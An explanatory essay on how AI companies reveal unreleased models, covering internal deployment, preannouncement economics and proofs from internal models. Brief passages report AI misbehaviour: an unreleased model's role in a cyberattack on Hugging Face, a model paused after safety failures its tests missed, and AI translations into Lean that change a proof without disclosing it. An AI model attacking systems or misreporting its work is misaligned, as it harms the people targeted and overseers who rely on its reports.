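# How AI companies disclose models before release, and what this does to forecasts and public trust

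## What a company can reveal about a model before launch

An AI model is a set of numerical settings that a company produces by training on very large amounts of text, images and other data. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, is a product that lets people use several such models. Weeks or months can pass between when a model first works and when customers can use it, and the public often learns something about it during that time. The company may publish a proof that the model found or warn of a danger it poses, an employee may mention it in an interview, or somebody may leak its name. *Pre-release disclosure* is any public information about a model that comes out before ordinary customers can use it, whether or not the company intended it to. For example, in a notice on 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability in a coming model,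 Astra.

How much such a notice tells an outsider depends a good deal on how far along the model is.

### From pretraining to general release

Developers collect, clean and filter data, then pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. Companies have a commercial reason to keep quiet at this stage. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that details of a company's computing budget or model families could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release.

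In post-training, developers make the base model useful by training it further on chosen examples or by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones. Companies can disclose information even at this stage, while the model is still changing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Its post *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reported on training runs for future versions of Astra before any ordinary customer had used the first.

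Developers alternate between training a model and testing it until the results satisfy them, and they save copies along the way. Each copy is a *model version*, the model as it was at one point in training, and several versions can carry the same name. For example, Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, published a *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the test results in it come from the final version, but some of the worrying behaviour comes from earlier ones, and some of the risk analysis used a "helpful only" version without safeguards. A claim that "Mythos Preview did this" may therefore describe a version that no customer received.

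The next stage is *internal deployment*, in which a company's own staff and systems use a model, whether or not the company releases it. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage internal infrastructure. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. It then deployed an early version internally on 24 February 2026.

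Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety group Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Read literally, this would exclude a model as soon as one outside partner gets access. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged tasks inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Their definition fits Mythos Preview better, since Anthropic's staff kept using it heavily after partners had access.

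A *limited release* gives access only to chosen outside organisations. Anthropic let government bodies and other outside groups test Mythos Preview. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, it published the system card and offered the model to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The last stage is *general release*, when any customer can use a model through an app or a programming interface. Mythos Preview did not reach this stage, but a later Anthropic model did. Anthropic released that model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the form for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

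OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the same path more coarsely, into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), each with its own precautions. During research the company tries to contain the model, during internal deployment it watches the model's behaviour closely, and misuse by customers becomes a main concern only at external deployment.

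An *unreleased model* is one that a company has trained but that the general public cannot use, and it may never be released. Mythos Preview stopped at limited release. Another model stopped earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated an unreleased model, never publicly named, which had played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A company can also withdraw access it has already given. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) described a long-running OpenAI model whose internal use the company paused and then partly restored. OpenAI credited that model with work that led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model's tests before internal deployment had missed the behaviour that caused the pause.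 A company's account of a model's risks can therefore go out of date before launch, even if the company gives it sincerely.

### Six facts, and how they come apart

Before launch, a company can reveal or withhold six facts about a model: that it exists, which model it is, what it can do, who can use it, what risks it poses, and when it will be released. Companies often reveal only a few of these at once. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental model had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. This revealed that the model existed and what it could do, but not its name. On 28 May 2026 Anthropic promised all customers models with abilities like those of Mythos in the "coming weeks", according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). The promise gave an approximate release date and level of ability,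 but no product name.

The opposite happened with Astra. The table groups the contents of OpenAI's 7 August notice, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), under the six facts.

| Fact | What OpenAI gave | What OpenAI left out |
|---|---|---|
| That the model exists | Astra is "one of our upcoming models" | Nothing |
| Which model it is | A codename, and a statement that Astra had no part in exploiting Hugging Face | Final product name and version |
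| What it can do | Significant advances in coding and cybersecurity as an agent | All test scores |
| Who can use it | Internal activities only, some of them on hold; outside testing planned | Names of the testers, plans for customers |
| What risks it poses | A Critical level of cyber ability, which OpenAI could not rule out | A firm rating |
| When it will be released | "Upcoming" | Any date |

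The row on risk needs some care. "Critical" is a term from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own set of rules for dangerous abilities, and it is a level above "High", where the company had placed earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity in either of two ways. It can find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-defended real-world critical systems, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a broad goal. OpenAI did not claim on 7 August that Astra could do either. It had run the relevant tests over the previous few days and reached its conclusion only the night before, so "cannot rule out" described the state of the evidence as much as the model. (By 1 September the company had made up its mind that Astra did meet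 the threshold.)

OpenAI gave the story first to a news site, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared the same day. But OpenAI's notice gave no release date, so readers could not measure a delay. The notice listed a pause in some internal activities, stricter security and more testing.

A model's *release lag* is the time from its first public disclosure to its general release. If a company first mentions a model on 1 March and puts it on general sale on 1 June, the lag is three months. A model that never goes beyond limited release has no release lag. People bet on release dates in *prediction markets*, where they trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as a company releasing a certain model by 31 December. When a company has disclosed only a codename and no date, traders can disagree a lot about when the model will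 be released.

Different outsiders want different facts about an unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use, and drew up a list of what developers should disclose. It covers how an internal model is related to the public ones, how it scores on a few tests relevant to automating AI research, how long it works without human steering, what safeguards surround it and roughly how many employees can use it. They suggest that a company could protect business secrets by telling auditors and regulators about a model's family first and the public a little later. The list omits the release date, which would matter much more to a forecaster or a customer. The omission fits the list's purpose, because a model with access to a company's training systems can do harm there whether or not it is ever released.

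### The channels

Facts about a model reach the public before launch by several routes. A *research post* is a company's article on what a model achieved, such as a proof or a competition score. A safety notice, like the one on Astra, is a short statement about a danger the company has found or suspects in one model. A *risk report* is a periodic document on the risks of a company's models, including those in internal use only; Anthropic published its first under its current safety policy in February 2026. Executives and other staff reveal details by accident, or hint at them on purpose, in interviews and on social media. Leaks expose documents and names that the company meant to keep secret. Public traces are small signs of a model in places anyone can look, such as an unfamiliar name in an app's code.

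A *codename* is a working name, like Astra, that may or may not become the product name. An *anonymous test model* is an unreleased model that a company lets the public use under a false or neutral name to collect feedback. For example, visitors to a comparison website might vote on answers from a model with an invented name and no stated maker.

A *system card* is a document in which a company describes one model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. Companies used to publish it on launch day. Anthropic publishes one each time it releases a model, and OpenAI promised to publish Astra's at launch. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. The card was well over two hundred pages long, and almost none of its readers could try the model.

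### Why the question grew in 2026

In April 2025 Stix and colleagues predicted that the most advanced AI systems would exist first inside the companies that build them, and that a growing number might never be released. They argued that researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company, so a model that can do part of it may be worth more to the company used internally than sold. They had little evidence for this at the time, and admitted that outsiders knew little about how companies were using their own models.

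A year later, Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview described heavy internal use of the model for coding and generating data. Charnock and colleagues cite the company's figure of a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from the model. Anthropic's staff also made heavy use of a later model, which the company called only "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company had no plans to release it.

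The *internal-public gap* is how far a company's best internal model is ahead of its best released one, measured in months or in points on an index of ability. For example, Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, while the company's previous frontier model was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later called the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview a "striking leap", but for the first six weeks its customers had no system card where they could read about it.

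The gap would matter less if outsiders had other ways to learn about models before release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies have become more open about external releases, but that far less is known about how they decide on internal ones. Once a model is on sale, members of the public test it and complain about it, and the company often improves it in response. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use brings no such scrutiny. It contrasts this with medicine, where a drug company must send its trial plans and results to the American regulator before and during testing, long before patients can buy the drug.

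It is hard to say how common internal-only models are, because nobody can count them from outside. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. Many of the others may have been short experiments that nobody relied on for real work, but some may have been as useful as Model 2. Most of the known cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which chose to talk about them.

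## Why companies announce early and leave out names and dates

Economists call the announcement of a product before people can buy it a *preannouncement*. In the 1960s, IBM announced its System/360 computers long before they went on sale, and the US Department of Justice accused it of using premature announcements to hurt competitors. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), in *Vaporware*, recount the usual defence of preannouncements, which is that true information helps buyers and a company that lies soon loses its reputation. Much of the later research is about when that defence holds.

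### How an announcement makes buyers wait

Suppose an office needs new accounting software, and a program better than those on sale now is three months from release. If the office hasn't heard of it, the office buys one of the current programs and may keep it for years, because by then the staff have learned it and the files are in its format. If the maker of the better program announces it now, the office may wait.

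Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied goods that become more useful as more people use compatible ones. A buyer who waits for a new product doesn't add to the old one's users and is likely to adopt the new one early, so a well-timed announcement can decide which product wins. The announcement can be good or bad for buyers as a group. The first people to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so a market can stay with an old product for too long. It can also move too fast and strand the people who own the old one. Dranove and Gandal (2003) provide some evidence that announcements slow buyers down. They found that the advance announcement of DIVX, a video disc format, slowed the adoption of its rival, DVD.

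Levy (1996), in an essay also called *Vaporware*, points out that every announcement in Farrell and Saloner's model is true. Real software companies were less reliable. "Vaporware" is a mocking name for software that arrives long after its promised date, or never. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, found that 47% of 123 important software products that companies announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 were more than three months late. These delays don't show that anyone lied, since software projects often overrun. But Bayus and colleagues also built a model in which some companies lie, announcing a product early to persuade rivals not to develop their own.

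Missing a launch date can be expensive. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that failed to launch a product on time, and found that news of the delay cut a company's market value by 5.25% on average.

### When buyers can believe an announcement

A preannouncement is usually *cheap talk*, meaning that a company loses nothing by making it and buyers have no recourse if it turns out to be false. Every company wants buyers to wait for its product, so a company with a weak product has as much reason to promise a great one as a company that has one. Buyers who understand this should ignore both companies' promises.

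Choi and colleagues show how this changes when the company has to sell something again later. In their model there are two rounds. In each round the new product turns out either good or weak, and the company knows which before buyers do. A company with a weak product tells the truth in the first round if

δN(θH + (1 − θ)L) ≥ ML

M is the number of extra buyers who would wait now if the company lied, and N is the number of extra buyers who would wait next time if it had been honest. H and L are the profits per waiting buyer on a good product and a weak one, respectively. θ is the chance that the company's next product is good, and δ is the weight the company gives to the future.

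Suppose M = 100, N = 40, H = $3, L = $1 and δ = 1. Lying earns $100 now. For a company with a 90% chance of a good product next time, honesty is worth 40 × $2.80 = $112, so it admits that its current product is weak. For a company with a 20% chance, honesty is worth only 40 × $1.40 = $56, so it bluffs. Announcements therefore carry some information, but less than they would if every company were honest. Buyers who discount them accordingly do better, on average, than they would if companies couldn't announce anything. This assumes that one buyer's choice doesn't affect the others. Where compatibility matters, the harm that Farrell and Saloner described can still occur.

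Levy's model of release dates is less reassuring. A company can release an upgrade early, in the middle or late, and only the company knows which. A company that will be late gains by promising an early date only if buyers already think an early release is more than 50% likely. Levy describes successful vaporware as a company cashing in on its reputation, so a company with a good record is in the best position to mislead people once. However, the company in his model has only one upgrade to sell, whereas the company in Choi and colleagues' model has another product coming and more to lose.

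Evidence can also make an announcement credible. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, found that investors rewarded announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, and ignored those a company could easily take back. But investors are not especially good judges of the product itself. According to Michigan State University's *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (2017), their reactions to 208 advance announcements of new vehicles correctly predicted the vehicles' performance only 48% to 55% of the time, about as often as chance.

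### The choice as an inequality

Customers are only part of the audience. Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) describe preannouncements as signals to competitors, distributors and investors as well, and an AI company also has researchers whom it would like to keep. Roughly, then, a company should announce early when

G > S + p × C

- G is the gain from customers, staff and investors who wait for the new model instead of going elsewhere.
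- S is the lost sales of the current model.
- p is the chance that the company misses its promise.
- C is what a missed promise costs it.

The table gives an example of this for an imaginary company deciding whether to announce a model and whether to include a launch month. All the numbers are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| | With a launch month | Without a date |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, G | 100 | 85 |
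| Lost sales, S | 30 | 30 |
| Missed promise, p × C | 0.40 × 200 = 80 | 0.05 × 200 = 10 |
| G − S − p × C | −10 | +45 |

If the company announces a launch month, it does worse than if it had kept quiet. If it announces the model without a date, some customers lose patience, so the gain falls from 100 to 85. But the company then breaks its promise only if it never releases the model, which is much less likely than missing a launch month, so it comes out 45 ahead.

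This depends on people staying interested without a date. In the example, the gain would have to fall below 40 before saying nothing became the better choice. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* suggests that interest can hold up well without one. In August 2026, an OpenAI employee's post about Codex, the company's coding tool, set off so much speculation about Astra's launch date that some people used numerology to guess it, though people who guess dates online aren't necessarily customers.

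Leaving out the product name helps in a similar way. Customers are less likely to put off buying the current model if they can't tell what would replace it, so S falls. If the company later drops the unreleased model or sells a different version, nobody can point to a named product that never arrived.

S also depends on the company, since a small one has few current sales to lose. *Vaporware* (2008), another paper with that title, finds that a misleading announcement benefits only a company with a small market share and a much better product on the way.

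### Reasons that have little to do with sales

Companies announce some results early to get credit for them. Whoever publishes a proof first usually gets the credit, so a company that waited until its next product launch could lose that credit to a rival. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the product's name or launch date, so OpenAI could announce its 2025 Mathematical Olympiad result without either.

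Another reason to announce early is to warn people who defend computer systems. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, called *Project Glasswing*, gave organisations such as Apple and Cisco a head start in securing important software. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the security risks were credible and the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off. This motive explains why a company would announce early but not why it would leave out the date, since defenders would want to know how long they have to repair their systems before attackers get a similar model.

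A company may also want to be open about risk. OpenAI said it published its August notice on Astra because it thought the public and the safety and security communities should know about a possible shift in capabilities. A sceptic could say that calling a model dangerous is a good way to advertise its power. An announcement can serve both purposes. In its September post, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, and called it the company's most aligned model to date. But it also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. A company that only wanted customers to wait for its model would have little reason to volunteer this.

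### Why companies often cannot give a date

Often a company leaves out the release date because it doesn't have a reliable one. Training can go wrong, or the company can decide not to release the result. Ordinary software has the same problem. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects, the Standish Group, a research firm, found that companies had cancelled more than 30% of them before completion.

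Safety tests can suddenly disrupt a release schedule. If OpenAI had promised a launch date for Astra the day before the August tests, the tests would have put that date in doubt. On 18 August OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. By 1 September it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

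Even a finished model needs enough computers to serve it. A draft announcement that Fortune (2026) found in March described Mythos as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warned that late data centres could force Anthropic to limit use, delay new customers or buy costlier computing elsewhere. Safety measures also use computing power. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks.

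Companies also have reason to keep launch plans from rivals. Gerlach (2004) modelled a newcomer deciding whether to announce a product early, and found that it might stay quiet if an announcement could lead the established company to cut prices before the product arrived. An AI company that gives a launch date helps its competitors time their own launches or discounts. Securities law gives companies that sell shares a further reason to be careful. Some companies give dates anyway, as Elon Musk has often done for the Grok models.

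### Where the theory fits AI

An early announcement is less likely to freeze the market in AI, because many customers pay by the month or by use and can work with today's model until a better one arrives. Choi and colleagues assume instead that somebody who buys now can't switch when the new product comes out. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted Matt Rogers, head of the household technology company Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". It also reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, according to the payments company Ramp. Customers who can switch easily have little reason to delay buying or to stop using the current model. Both G and S are therefore smaller than in the classic cases, and more of what remains in G probably comes from investors, staff and businesses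 that are choosing a long-term supplier.

An announcement is also unlikely to deter rivals. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* considers an established company that exaggerates its plans so that a competitor won't develop the same product. That makes sense if the competitor hasn't started, but the big AI companies usually have, and they replace their models within months. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Claude Opus 4.6 was only two months old when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which outperformed it. A rival that is already testing a model can respond within weeks by releasing it sooner, so news of a strong competitor seems more likely to make the rival hurry than give up.

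The prediction about dates fits the evidence much better. On 1 September OpenAI had judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, yet according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it declined to give a time frame beyond "soon". Anthropic became more specific as it got closer to a release. In April it called wide access to models like Mythos an eventual goal that depended on safeguards it planned to try out first on a new Opus model. By late May it was promising such models within weeks. This fits the inequality, which implies that a company is more willing to give a date once it is unlikely to miss it.

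The prediction about honesty fits only in part. An AI company sells a new model every few months, so customers soon find out if it exaggerated, and it soon needs them to believe it again. By Choi and colleagues' reasoning, that should keep a strong company fairly honest about what its models can do. But a broken promise hurts a company's reputation only if somebody can check it, and a promise to release something "soon" is very hard to check. Leaving out the date makes an announcement less risky for the company, but it also gives outsiders less reason to rely on its hints about timing. They have more reason to believe a claim about ability when the company publishes a proof or lets outside partners test the model.

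## Research posts that report results from unreleased models

If a company reports that an internal model scored 90% on a programming test, outsiders have to trust its account of which model it used, how many times it ran the test and how it marked the answers. But a mathematician can check a published proof without using the model. Between July 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic researchers made four announcements of this kind that attracted wide attention.

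### A gold-medal score from an experimental model

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced on X that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics competition for school students. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement. The model had worked under the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score.

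OpenAI, not the Olympiad, arranged this grading, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) pointed out that nobody had independently confirmed the result. But OpenAI also posted the proofs online, so anyone who knew enough mathematics could grade them again. It was harder to check that a machine had written them unaided. Correct proofs didn't show this, because the problems were already public and some of the students had solved the same five, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's word.

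Wei didn't name the model. He said it wasn't GPT-5, which was due soon, and that OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for "several months". His colleague Jerry Tworek later said a release was possible by the end of the year. On cost, another colleague, Noam Brown, said only that the model thinks for hours, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o1 thought for seconds.

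The announcement also gave outsiders a rare chance to measure the gap between internal and public models. According to The Decoder, the testing site MathArena had just tried several public models on the same six problems. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. OpenAI's internal model scored 22 points more. Some of that lead may have come from longer thinking rather than a better model, but OpenAI didn't publish enough about the computing it used for outsiders to tell how much.

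The timing caused a dispute. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had held back its own result because the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had been recognised. Brown said OpenAI had spoken to one organiser, who asked it to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days after OpenAI and missed the first headlines, but the Olympiad's own coordinators had graded its proofs.

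### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement he knew was a carefully scaled square grid, which gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. As n grows, c/log log n shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

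On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had proved Erdős wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements of n points have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs one unit apart, where δ is a positive number that doesn't depend on n. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model generalised Erdős's grid. Each point of a square grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems, which form grids in many dimensions, and projected those grids onto the plane. The richer systems contain many more numbers of size exactly 1, and each of these produces many pairs of points one unit apart.

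OpenAI had the proof checked before it announced anything. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine outside mathematicians, gives a simplified version of the proof and their opinions of it. Daniel Litt, who knew some of the number theory involved, wrote that two OpenAI researchers had asked him to check the proof and that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he didn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess it in detail, and instead discussed what it implied about AI. But he said he would have recommended the paper without hesitation if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

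OpenAI had a reason to be careful, because in October 2025 one of its vice-presidents, Kevin Weil, had posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The blog Live in the Future (2026) recounts that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the Erdős problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. It takes people who know the field to tell whether a correct proof is also new, and in May Bloom was one of the nine.

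OpenAI described the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, but did not give the model's name, version or release date. Alon and colleagues say in a footnote that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the writing with Codex. OpenAI also published an abridged version of the model's reasoning.

### Two thirds of the zeros

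The Riemann zeta function is a formula whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for the spread of the primes are on one vertical line, the critical line. By 2026 nobody had proved this conjecture, called the *Riemann hypothesis*, but mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros are on the line.

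Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a post of 10 August, reported that "an unreleased research version of Claude" had raised this figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (copies of the model that each work on part of a task). The new bound was a by-product of the second attempt. Sumner contributed little except messages such as "keep going".

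*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* lists Claude as its author. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof, and two outside experts on the zeta function, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that the problem had needed a real new idea and that Claude seemed to have provided one. He also said that this approach had no path to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Even a bound of 100% wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because a vanishingly small share of the infinitely many zeros could still be off the critical line. Anthropic also said that it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof.

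Outsiders can learn very little about which model Anthropic used from the phrase "research version of Claude". Claude is the name of Anthropic's family of models, so customers who later bought a new Claude couldn't tell whether it was the one that had found the bound. OpenAI avoided this problem in September, when it presented new mathematical results from GPT-6 Astra in the week it released the model, according to Axios' *AI is changing math*.

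### The Riemann hypothesis

Three months later, on 20 November 2026, Alpöge published a note on his website announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he said he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) observed in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no paper came with the four-page note. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code, which also proved a more general version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions. Torres (2026) reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

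An employee published this, not the company, so it wasn't strictly a research post. It also came just after Anthropic's record-breaking share listing. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), a story from Bloomberg, reported that Alpöge had messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the Sunday before to ask about making the proof public. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but said he couldn't bear to wait any longer. Torres adds that Alpöge had discussed a constraint on the timing with the company's leaders. That constraint was probably the listing.

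*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a detailed record of the proof and its checks, credits "Claude" without a version. A reader can't tell from that credit alone whether Alpöge used a model available to customers or one that only Anthropic's staff had.

The human contribution was also much larger than in August. According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine contrasted months of repeated work under an expert's guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore very strong evidence of what Claude can do with an expert number theorist,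 but much weaker evidence of what it could have done alone.

### How outsiders check a proof without the model

Nobody could have read the proof's 17 million lines in a weekend, but Alpöge had written it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Every step of a Lean proof has to follow from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. A person still has to make sure the kernel is checking the right thing. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof from an AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through them for Alpöge's proof.

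1. *Does the Lean statement mean what mathematicians mean?* The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had vetted the wording. Nobody had to rely on Alpöge's version.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. *Does it prove that statement and not a similar one?* Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib, and found that they were the same.
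4. *Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?* Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, all accepted the proof.

The communities certified the proof on 21 November, a day after its release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) had reported by the first evening that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product. The verdicts came from the proof checkers, though, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone could run them again, which limits the apparent conflict of interest. On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and it also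 passed.

Some Lean checks cover less. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a translation of the unit distance proof into 14,831 lines of Lean that assumes two older published theorems without proving them. A separate translation of roughly 33,000 lines assumes the same two. These checks show only that the conjecture is false if the two theorems hold, though number theorists have used both for decades.

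A Lean check can also miss mistakes in a written paper. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. An AI that translates a paper into Lean may prove the theorem in a different way without disclosing the change, so the theorem can be true even if the paper's argument is wrong. This matters to readers who want to know whether the model can write a sound argument for people.

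Checking a proof also can't show who found it, but the difficulty of the problem gives some evidence. A person could have secretly written the Olympiad proofs, since teenagers could solve those problems. This is much less plausible for the unit distance problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for 80 years, although an outsider still can't rule out that somebody gave the model a useful hint.

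### What a proof leaves unknown

Suppose a model has a chance p of proving a certain theorem each time it tries. The chance that it succeeds at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table compares three imaginary models that each get 200 tries.

| Chance of success per try | Average number of tries per proof | Chance of at least one proof in 200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | Almost 100% |
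| 5% | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 63% |

All three models would probably produce a proof, and the company could announce each proof in the same words. But the first model is a hundred times as reliable as the third, and an outsider who sees only the finished proof can't tell which model produced it.

OpenAI released some evidence on this in May. After verifying the proof, it ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of *test-time compute*, the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* interprets the resulting chart as showing that the internal model solved the problem only half of the time even with the largest budget. That success rate makes the result more impressive, because it means the model needs two tries on average and the proof wasn't a fluke.

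However, the 50% applies to one problem, which OpenAI singled out after the model had solved it. The company said it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but not how many there were or how many the model failed to solve. Litt wrote that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far had come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A model that solves one problem out of 500 is much less capable than a model that solves one out of five, even if the solution is just as correct. OpenAI had been clearer about the total in February, when *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that the company had run an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research-level questions, and shared the model's attempts.

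Anthropic gave different details in August. Its model used 31 million output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes, which would cost $1,550 at, say, $50 per million. The true cost was probably higher, because agents also have to read a lot of text, and Anthropic gave no figure for that. Outsiders can still conclude that the result didn't need a giant budget. The company also reported what the 60 subagents had done. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 (half of the total) tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper.

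Anthropic gave no success rate. If each try costs $1,550 and one try in ten succeeds, a proof costs $15,500 on average. The company didn't report running the project again, so outsiders can't calculate the real average. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is a transcript of one subagent's work, covering three and a half hours and 53 uses of software tools. The subagent found that the approach it had been given led nowhere, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions hadn't suggested. The transcript leaves out the model's thinking text. It is also only one of about 60, and it comes from a subagent that found something.

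The proofs also don't show how far the unreleased model was ahead of released ones. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture with a small hint. A small hint can help a lot here, since Gowers wrote that he had never thought to look for a counterexample because he was fairly sure the conjecture was true. Even so, customers already had a model that could do much of the work, and nobody had thought to try it on the conjecture.

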